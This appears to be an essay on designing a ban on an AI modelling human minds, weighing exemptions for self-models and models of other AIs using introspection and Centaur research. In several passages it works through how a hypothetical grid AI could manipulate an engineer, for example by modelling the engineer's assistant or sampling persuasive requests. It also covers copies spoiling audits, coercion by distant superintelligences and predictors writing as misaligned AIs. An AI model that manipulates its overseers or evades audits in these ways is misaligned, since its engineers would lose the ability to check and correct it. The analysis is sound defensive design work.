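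Zhu and colleagues could read what was true from many attention heads, but most heads carried no information about what Noor believed. A small group in the middle layers predicted her belief with over 80% accuracy, and some heads encoded both her belief and the truth. When the researchers shifted the heads' activity in a direction that separates the two, the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

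Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" can answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup. They located a small part of the model's internal activity that holds the colour and replaced it with the same part from a sentence about another colour. The model then answered with the new colour whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. A different part of the activity, at the point where the question is asked, selects which of the two the model reports. They found the same arrangement in three families of models.

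These models keep the contents of beliefs and the facts in the same store, and distinguish them by how they select from it. Deleting the store would damage the model's knowledge of the cup as well as its knowledge of Anna. Builders might instead disable the selection of other people's beliefs, though nobody has shown that a model couldn't relearn it. Both studies compare a character's belief with the facts of a story, but a model may know those facts without modelling its own mind.

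Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested self-knowledge more directly, using a game about objects in containers. Players see objects go into boxes and bags, and some players leave the room and come back. Someone then has to name what a container holds, and a correct answer scores a point for their team. A player can give up half a point to ask or tell another player something. A player who left the room while others stayed should ask their teammate, because someone may have swapped the object.

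Ackerman tested 28 language models. When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, recent models did as well as people at judging what teammates and opponents knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising when their own information might be out of date. A model's score on this last task was unrelated to its scores on the others. When the models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

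This is evidence against a single ability for modelling both self and others, at least when models answer immediately. But it doesn't support the exemption, which requires a model to understand itself without understanding others, because these models showed the opposite pattern. The written reasoning may have worked by letting a model treat itself as another character in the story, which would be close to what Carruthers describes in people.

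Training can also make self-models and models of others more alike. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) introduced *self-other overlap* fine-tuning, which runs a model on matching prompts about itself and someone else, then trains it to reduce the difference in internal activity between them. The aim is to make models less deceptive. Builders of a behaviourist AI would want to increase the difference instead, and might lose any honesty the overlap provides.

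### How well language models predict themselves

The first premise requires an accurate self-model, and language models don't yet have a very good one. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to prompts they had not answered, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

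| Predictor | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable than Llama. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself partly shifted too, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

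Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with a model working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that this gives a model private information about itself without reasoning about its own states. The lack of such reasoning matters for whether the ability counts as introspection, but it doesn't affect the transfer argument, because someone could run the same kind of simulation on another agent's situation.

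The models predicted their own behavior too inaccurately for the transfer to be very useful. A model that predicts itself correctly 48.5% of the time and agrees with a person 85% of the time is guaranteed to be right about that person only 33.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Training in self-prediction didn't clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, where the transfer should be easiest.

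Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%. Knowing how easily an agent gives way to pressure would help someone manipulate it, and GPT-4o learned this about Llama from examples as well as Llama learned it about itself. If the same is true of people, the exemption for self-models adds little to the danger of manipulation, but limits on recording people's behaviour become more important.

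Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice their own internal states by adding a pattern of activity that stands for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by a related team, reports no false alarms in this kind of test. It also reports that a small trained addition to the model's activity improved detection by about 75%, so models are better at this than their default performance shows.

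Models may notice something less specific than a thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models and found that the models could often detect that something had happened without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. This ability is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't help a model to model others, since detecting a disturbance in its own activity doesn't help it predict what an engineer will approve.

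Other results conflict, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed:

- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have access to their own policies that outsiders lack, though the skill doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.
- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no such advantage when models judged sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.
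- *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that could identify how much randomness its own output contained. A different model could tell this equally well by reading the text.
- In the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question, converted to numbers, did as well as the model.

This is a good objection to the transfer argument as a description of present systems, but a poor basis for a permanent exemption. Builders would grant the exemption so that the AI could understand itself better, and each improvement in its self-model would also improve the AI's predictions of similar agents.

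### When the self-model is part of the world model

In theory, a capable agent should link what it knows about itself to what it knows about others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that include themselves in their model of the world. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" made up of the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which may contain other agents. The agent uses one model to predict both its observations and its actions, so its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

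Suppose the grid AI doesn't know whether its own policy is careful or bold, and doesn't know this about its neighbour's AI either. It gives each an even chance of being careful. Because both probably come from the same base model, it thinks there is a 90% chance that they match. When it finds that it has acted carefully, its confidence that the neighbour's AI is careful rises from 50% to 90%.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this link for a given universe by

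S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

Here w is the agent's initial probability for a policy, an environment or the two together. In the example, both AIs are careful with probability 0.45. Without the link, this would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so S is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. The link lowers a standard upper limit on the agent's total prediction error by the same 0.85 bits if both AIs are careful, and raises it by about 2.3 bits if only one is.

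A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases where linking makes no difference. But they prove that an agent with linked beliefs does at least as well on average as one with unlinked beliefs, if it weights the possible universes by its own initial probabilities. They expect the benefit to be greatest in new situations, where an agent can use its self-model to anticipate others that resemble it.

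They also prove that if an agent's initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with two separate models. It updates the self-model only from its own actions and the world model only from what it observes. This looks like a way to exempt self-models from the ban, since a behaviourist AI with this structure could predict its own later steps without learning anything about its neighbour.

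But the separation is hard to maintain in a general learner. A world with two agents of the same kind has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that gives more weight to simpler universes, as AIXI does, always starts with some link between itself and its environment. Builders would have to suppress a connection that good reasoning tends to find, as in the basement example. The large models behind today's AI agents make the separation even harder to maintain, because they predict actions and observations with a single network.

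An AI's model of itself is also a nearly complete model of its copies. Suppose two identical AIs play a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. An AI that links its beliefs about itself and its copy expects the copy to choose as it does, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Two towns that run the same grid AI would benefit from this. But if one copy of the grid AI checks another's plans, the exemption lets the copy being checked model the checker in detail, which spoils the audit for the reason Kumar and Garrabrant gave about human judges. Binder and colleagues also warn that models able to introspect might coordinate with their copies without communicating.

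### Where people and AIs differ

An AI that resembles people on average may still differ from them where a manipulator needs accuracy. People get tired, worry about their jobs and hate to admit mistakes, while an AI that has read about all this may not be subject to any of it. An average agreement of 85% can hide the difference. Suppose the grid AI and the engineer face 100 decisions:

- In 80 routine cases, they agree 95% of the time, which makes 76 agreements.
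- In 20 cases where fatigue or pressure matters, they agree 45% of the time, which makes 9.

In the 20 difficult cases, a self-model with 90% accuracy guarantees only 45% + 90% − 100% = 35% accuracy about the engineer, which is less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between approval and rejection.

The objection is strong against a self-model used alone, but a behaviourist AI would also have its permitted behavioural models. Suppose ten of the 20 difficult cases arise after midnight, and the engineer agrees with the AI in only one of those and in eight of the other ten. The AI could see this in its records and add a rule to expect the opposite of its own choice after midnight. Its predictions would then match the engineer's choices in 17 of the 20 cases (85%), and the guarantee would rise from 35% to 75%. The records alone would be permitted, and so would the exempted self-model,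 but together they make a fairly good model of a particular person.

A manipulator can also misjudge some messages, because it needs only one that works. The grid AI could write 100 versions of a request and send the one that its self-model rates as most persuasive, though some of the highest ratings would be errors.

### Which self-models are safe to exempt

Whether a self-model transfers depends mainly on whether the AI can give it someone else's situation and get back a choice.

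| Self-model | Use for predicting a copy | Use for predicting a person |
|---|---|---|
| Record of its own successes and failures | High on the same tasks | Very low |
| Schedule that it always follows | High if the copy has the same schedule | None |
| Alarm for unusual internal activity | None | None |
| Diagnosis of one faulty component | High for that component | Usually very low |
| Model of its choices in any described situation | Almost as high as for itself | Depends on how alike they are |

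The first three are safe to allow, and a ban on mind models may not cover them anyway. A record of 46 successful restarts out of 50, for example, contains nothing about what an engineer finds convincing. Records do transfer a little between AIs. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) discusses predictors that learn from several language models' past answers. They judge whether a particular model's answer will be correct about as well as classifiers that examine that model's internal activity, perhaps because the same questions are hard for all the models. This also suggests that, without an exemption, a behaviourist AI could still get much of the benefit of rating its own confidence.

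Diagnosing single components is the most useful exemption, because it would restore much of the debugging that a strict ban rules out. If the grid AI found the step that causes its bad holiday forecasts, a sibling would probably have the same fault, but the AI would learn almost nothing about the engineer. Builders would have to choose the components in advance. Forecasting and sensor processing are reasonable choices, but the part that weighs written arguments is not, because it is the most likely to work as people do. Builders would also need to limit how many components the AI can combine, or it could assemble a model of its whole mind from permitted pieces.

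A general model of the system's own choices should stay under the ban if the system has learned from human text or if its copies check its work. Allowing only questions about the AI's own possible situations wouldn't be enough, because the AI could predict a human reviewer by asking what it would do if it were tired and had a 40-page report to approve by morning. The exemption is much safer for a system that learned only from physical data and has no copies, because it would have little in common with anyone it might use its self-model to predict.

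## Whether an exemption for artificial agents brings back models of people

If the ban applied to reasoning about humans but not about AIs, the grid AI could examine its successor's reasoning and work out what a rival trading agent wants, in as much detail as it needed. This exemption seems to suit a system that deals mostly with machines, because the system would stay ignorant of the people it might manipulate. But many AIs work for people and act on what they have learned about them.

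### Predicting an assistant that predicts its user

Suppose the engineer on duty has an AI assistant that reads repair requests and forwards only those it expects the engineer to approve. The grid AI isn't allowed to model the engineer, but it can model the assistant. As it gets better at predicting which requests the assistant forwards, it also gets better at predicting what the engineer will approve.

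This is a general problem only if assistants act on models of their users, a good prediction of an assistant has to include its user model, and that model is accurate enough to matter.

Assistants do seem to act on such models. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked language models multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations, such as their education and intent. They then trained a small add-on that compresses a model's internal activity after a conversation into 128 numbers. The add-on inserts these numbers into a second copy of the model, which hasn't processed the conversation, and is trained to make that copy give the same answers about the user as the original.

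The researchers could change what a model inferred about its user by editing the numbers. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, edits changed 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for edits to the uncompressed activity and 13% for random edits. The edits were imprecise, since answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. Changing the user's inferred intent also changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

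Reading a user's traits from a chatbot's internal activity is weaker evidence that the chatbot models the user than altering that activity and observing the effect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study in which Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activity with accuracies of 94–98%. Simple counts of words and letter sequences in the conversations did almost as well without a language model. The 2024 accuracies therefore can't show that the chatbot models its user, though it may. This doesn't help the ban, because if wording reveals a user's age, an AI that predicts the assistant from the conversation can learn that age too.

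Predicting an assistant may require reconstructing its user model, depending on how competently the assistant uses that model. If users' reactions are part of the assistant's environment and meet the assumptions of the theorem Richens and colleagues proved, then how users react can be inferred from a sufficiently competent assistant's policy. Anyone with a complete model of that policy therefore has this information too. Cifuentes proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals, which brings the theorem closer to applying to specialised systems.

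The theorem does not apply to a recommender that optimizes only for the next click. If it shows a cooking video instead of the news, its choice reveals that the user is more likely to click on the cooking video, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. But a manipulator choosing between two messages only needs to know which one is more likely to work.

Language models also use their knowledge of others unreliably. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes experiments that changed models' internal beliefs about an opponent's strategy in repeated games. In only about 70% of trials did the models' play move towards what they would have done against an opponent with the new strategy. If an assistant ignores its own model of the user, anyone predicting the assistant can ignore it too. But developers want assistants to use what they know, so assistants will probably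 come to do this more reliably.

How much the grid AI learns about the engineer also depends on how well the assistant knows the engineer. The errors add up as they do for self-models. If the grid AI is right about the assistant 95% of the time and the assistant is right about the engineer 90% of the time, the grid AI is right about the engineer at least 85% of the time. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* that even a recommender's output scores can reveal much of a user's history and traits.

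### Centaur, an AI that predicts people

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices in psychology experiments. It is a good test of the exemption because it is an artificial agent built to behave like a person. If the ban exempted all AIs, the grid AI could study Centaur, copy it or run it.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained a small set of added parameters on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 experiments. The experiments were written out as text and included slot-machine games, memory tests and choices between lotteries.

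They scored each model by L, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. The table converts each score to a typical probability, e^(−L), which is the geometric mean of p.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
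| Slot-machine task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In another test, it took the place of human participants who had to predict moves in simple economic games. It predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. The human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial agent.

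Many cognitive scientists objected to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Science* (2025) reported that critics pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times and its ability to recall far more digits than people can.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows the experiments at all. On the four tasks it had predicted best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four. On two tasks, Centaur beat these models even when it saw only the sequence of past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice.

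Centaur is also worse at acting like a person than at predicting one. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a game with two slot machines, where one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. People notice the swap and change machines after a few rounds. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right in most rounds, but if it plays alone it never switches. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but when it played alone it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Namazova and colleagues also tested a different slot-machine game, in which Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play, and found that Centaur's play differed substantially from people's.

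These are serious problems for Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they don't make its predictions less useful to a manipulator choosing what to say to someone. If Centaur contains no human-like cognition, running it is also less likely to involve mindcrime. The finding about independent play does limit the danger, because an AI that planned ten messages ahead would have to simulate all the replies, and small errors would build up. An AI that read each reply before choosing its next message would avoid this problem and use Centaur in the way it works best.

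Builders could forbid the AI to use Centaur by name, but other models can do similar things. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave a description of one of the key tasks to other language models that had no special training. Some fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. The researchers meant this as a criticism of the claims about Centaur, but for the exemption it means that ordinary language models can also serve as models of people.

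### Agents that are partly people

The exemption also requires the AI to know which agents are artificial. Firms, email accounts and documents now often combine the work of people and AIs, and a detailed model of the AI's part can reveal the person's part too.

Suppose a supplier's AI handles 70% of its purchasing decisions and a manager handles the rest from the same account. The account accepts 51% of the grid AI's offers. If the grid AI has modelled the supplier's AI and knows that it accepts 60%, it can work out the manager's rate:

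(0.51 − 0.7 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.30

The manager accepts only 30% of offers. The grid AI could work out this rate for each kind of offer and infer what the manager likes, without modelling the manager directly. Documents cause a similar problem. If the supplier's AI drafts a letter and the manager edits it, an AI that can predict the draft can tell what the manager changed.

A test for whether a person or an AI wrote a message would help only when the message has a single author. If the test is right 95% of the time, it labels five of every 100 human messages as artificial, and the AI is then allowed to model their authors in full. A good test also has to represent how people write, which is already a small model of people. Digital signatures avoid guessing from style, but they show only whose key signed a message, not who wrote it.

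If a firm's AI sets prices and its board can reject them, there may be no answer to whether a given price was the AI's decision. The cautious rule is to treat any agent that a person can overrule as human. But then the exemption would cover only AIs that nobody can overrule, which are the most worrying ones to exempt.

### When the modelled mind is hostile

Distant superintelligences are artificial too, so a ban on human models alone would let the grid AI think about them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, describes how this could corrupt an AI's beliefs about what causes its observations:

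1. A distant superintelligence runs many copies of our AI, or of AIs that ours can't distinguish from itself.
2. Our AI asks what most probably causes the things it observes. If there are a million copies and it counts each as equally likely to be itself, it concludes that it is almost certainly in a simulation.
3. The superintelligence decides what is true in the simulation, such as who is really typing the commands.
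4. If our AI's goals refer to those causes, the superintelligence can now influence what it does.

For example, the grid AI might aim to do what "the people who cause these keystrokes" want. If it decides that a superintelligence causes the keystrokes, it will serve the superintelligence, even though its engineers are sitting at the keyboard.

The superintelligence might not have to run any copies, because the harm comes from our AI's model of the superintelligence. Under logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if its choice determined what accurate models of it will choose. A superintelligence that reasons this way would behave as though it could control our AI's model of it. If our AI predicts this, our AI expects the copies to exist.

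Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

- the AI reasons about what causes its observations, treating itself as part of the world;
- it thinks distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in our part of the universe;
- its goals can change in effect when its beliefs about its environment change.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, Christiano said he thought it "pretty futile" to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine. He was more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because it believes it is in a simulation, people can correct them and limit the damage, although every prediction system could make the same mistake at once. If it is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, it could make tens of thousands of mistakes.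 He called this a failure of learning, because an AI that keeps finding that it isn't in a simulation should eventually expect not to be.

The arithmetic supports Christiano as long as the two hypotheses predict different things. Suppose the AI starts 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and that each event it observes would be certain in the real world but has only an even chance in a simulation. Each event then halves the odds of a simulation, and after 17 events the AI thinks it is probably in the real world.

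Yudkowsky answered that the belief might be true. Simulating an early AI would take a superintelligence little compute, so if only real simulations would fool our AI, the superintelligence would run them. A process that removes only false beliefs would then not remove this one. A faithful simulation could also match the real world until the superintelligence chose to interfere, so our AI would have no earlier failures to learn from.

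Christiano replied that counting every copy as equally likely to be oneself is already a critical failure of learning. AIXI doesn't do this, because its hypotheses include simple predictors that reject the simulation argument.

Neither of them showed what a real system would learn, so removing one of the conditions seems wiser than relying on either argument. Yudkowsky suggests being wary of designs in which the AI's beliefs alone can cause a catastrophe, with no check that depends on something it senses directly. If a particular switch always stops the grid AI, engineers can still stop it no matter who it thinks is pressing the switch. A ban on human models also helps a little, because it discourages goals that depend on guessing what the programmers meant.

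Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* describes a more direct danger, in which an AI simulates a hostile superintelligence and the simulation gains control of the AI. Christiano was not worried about this. He thought that an AI with enough computing power to run the simulation would already be thinking about how to think, and would have to judge its own robustness anyway. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that deliberately uses only a fraction of its abilities but contains something smaller and hostile that does not hold back. Simulating a hostile superintelligence would also bring back models of people, because the simulated mind could work out how to manipulate the programmers even if the AI running it knew nothing about them.

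An AI can avoid thinking about aliens more easily than most subjects. Arbital points out that no aliens are visible, so leaving them out might not damage the rest of the AI's model of the world. Builders could therefore exclude distant superintelligences without excluding every artificial mind.

### Predicting what a misaligned AI would write

An AI can also take in hostile content without thinking about aliens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers language models that only predict text. It compares such a model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. To predict well, the model has to represent the world that produces the text, including how people affect each other. Users can get useful work from it by describing a situation and asking what comes next. They might describe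 a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later.

The most likely author of those results may be an AI, possibly without the users realising. If that AI is misaligned, an accurate predictor will write what a misaligned AI would write, even though the predictor has no bad aims. Suppose AIs will write 80% of the papers on some subject in 2040, and one in ten of those AIs is misaligned. Each predicted paper then has an 8% chance of coming from a misaligned AI. In 50 independent predictions, the chance of at least one such paper is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98%.

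Hubinger and colleagues would mainly deal with this by describing situations in which a human is the likely author. But users can specify only what the predictor would observe, such as a human name on a web page, and such details can be false. This remedy also conflicts with the exemption, because a ban that covers humans but not AIs forbids predicting human authors, which Hubinger and colleagues want, and allows predicting AI authors, which they fear.

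In 2023 this was mostly a concern about future text, but AIs now write a good deal of what people read, so a question about the present can have the same problem. Later training experiments by Tice and colleagues point to a related risk. Extra stories about badly behaved AIs made models slightly more likely to choose misaligned options in the situations those stories covered. Redwood Research's recursive forecasting deliberately has an AI predict another AI's forecast, so its answers can be trusted only if the later forecasters can be.

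### What a ban on modelling AIs would cost

A ban that also covered AIs would avoid these problems and the risk that a detailed model of an AI is conscious. But it would prevent the AI from helping to study AI minds, which has become part of alignment research. Arbital acknowledges that limiting what an AI can understand about minds would rule out several obvious ways of making progress.

In a recent example, Holmov and colleagues train a small add-on to recover what a model believes. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a network that learns to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The network can detect attempts to get round the model's safety training, and exposed cases where the model had used a hint without reporting it. People would struggle to do this by hand, because a large model's activity on a single prompt is a very long list of numbers.

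These tools also show how hard it would be to keep the exemption narrow. The decoder that detects hidden hints also accurately reports attributes of the user, and Holmov and colleagues built their method to read those attributes. They found that independently trained models represent their users in similar ways, so learning to read one assistant's user model may help with reading others.

Builders could give this research to a separate AI that examines the grid AI and its successors but controls no equipment. The grid AI does not need to study how assistants think, and the ban applies only to the grid AI. The research AI would lack the ban's protection, so it would need other safeguards and close supervision, and the grid AI should not see the research AI's reports on users.

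### Narrower exemptions

Builders who want some of the benefits in the same system could exempt less than all artificial minds.

| What the ban spares | Models of an AI's users | Agents that are partly human | Distant superintelligences | Studying AI minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AIs, in any detail | Allowed | Needs a test of authorship | Allowed | Allowed |
| Named AIs, in any detail | Allowed if a named AI has users | Builders check each agent | Excluded | Allowed for named AIs |
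| All AIs, behaviour only | Partly recoverable | Needs a test of authorship | Excluded in practice | Mostly excluded |
| Published commitments only | Only what the publisher reveals | Authorship doesn't matter | Excluded | Excluded |

Builders could list the AIs that the system may model in detail. They would leave distant superintelligences off the list, and they could check beforehand whether people share an agent's account. This would be manageable for a grid that deals with 200 other systems, but impractical at the rate Yudkowsky imagined, one new request per second. If each check took a minute, a day's 86,400 requests would take 1,440 hours, which would require 180 people working eight-hour days.

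The list of exempt agents would have to specify the version of each one, because an update can give a simple controller a model of its customers. It should also leave out any AI that serves individual people, which makes the engineer's assistant about the worst candidate. A controller at a neighbouring substation is a good one.

**Behaviour only.** The ban already permits simple behavioural models, so this exemption would matter only if it allowed more detailed records of AIs than of people. The danger is that such records can reveal beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a model the same case with different instructions and fits a single hidden number, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the model seems to believe something. That number has to account for whatever links the responses.

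A household assistant might turn on the heating at half past five, ask for a delivery after six and start the oven at quarter past six. The chance that its user is home by six would explain all three actions, even though it doesn't appear in the records. An AI that learned to predict the assistant from such records could end up inferring that number, which is a fact about a person. Limiting the records to totals would help, because the grid AI can get most of what it needs from the combined demand of assistants in 500 homes but can infer very little from it about any one resident.

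**Published commitments.** The AI could instead rely on what other agents publish about how they will act. For example, the neighbouring town's AI might promise to supply up to 20 megawatt-hours at £60 each until six o'clock, and deposit £5,000 that the grid AI's town receives if the power doesn't arrive. If a failure would cost the grid AI's town £5,000, the deposit covers it, so the grid AI doesn't need to know whether its neighbour is honest. The promise also binds the neighbouring town whether a person or an AI wrote it.

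This seems the best of the three for ordinary dealings. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did something similar by showing each other short programs, though they could rewrite those programs between rounds. Commitments should take a fixed form, with spaces for a price, an amount and a time, because a rival could put persuasive or hostile content in free text. The grid AI would still meet agents that refuse to publish anything or that cause harm in ways no promise covers. For those, it would have to rely on their past behaviour and on plans that work in the worst case.
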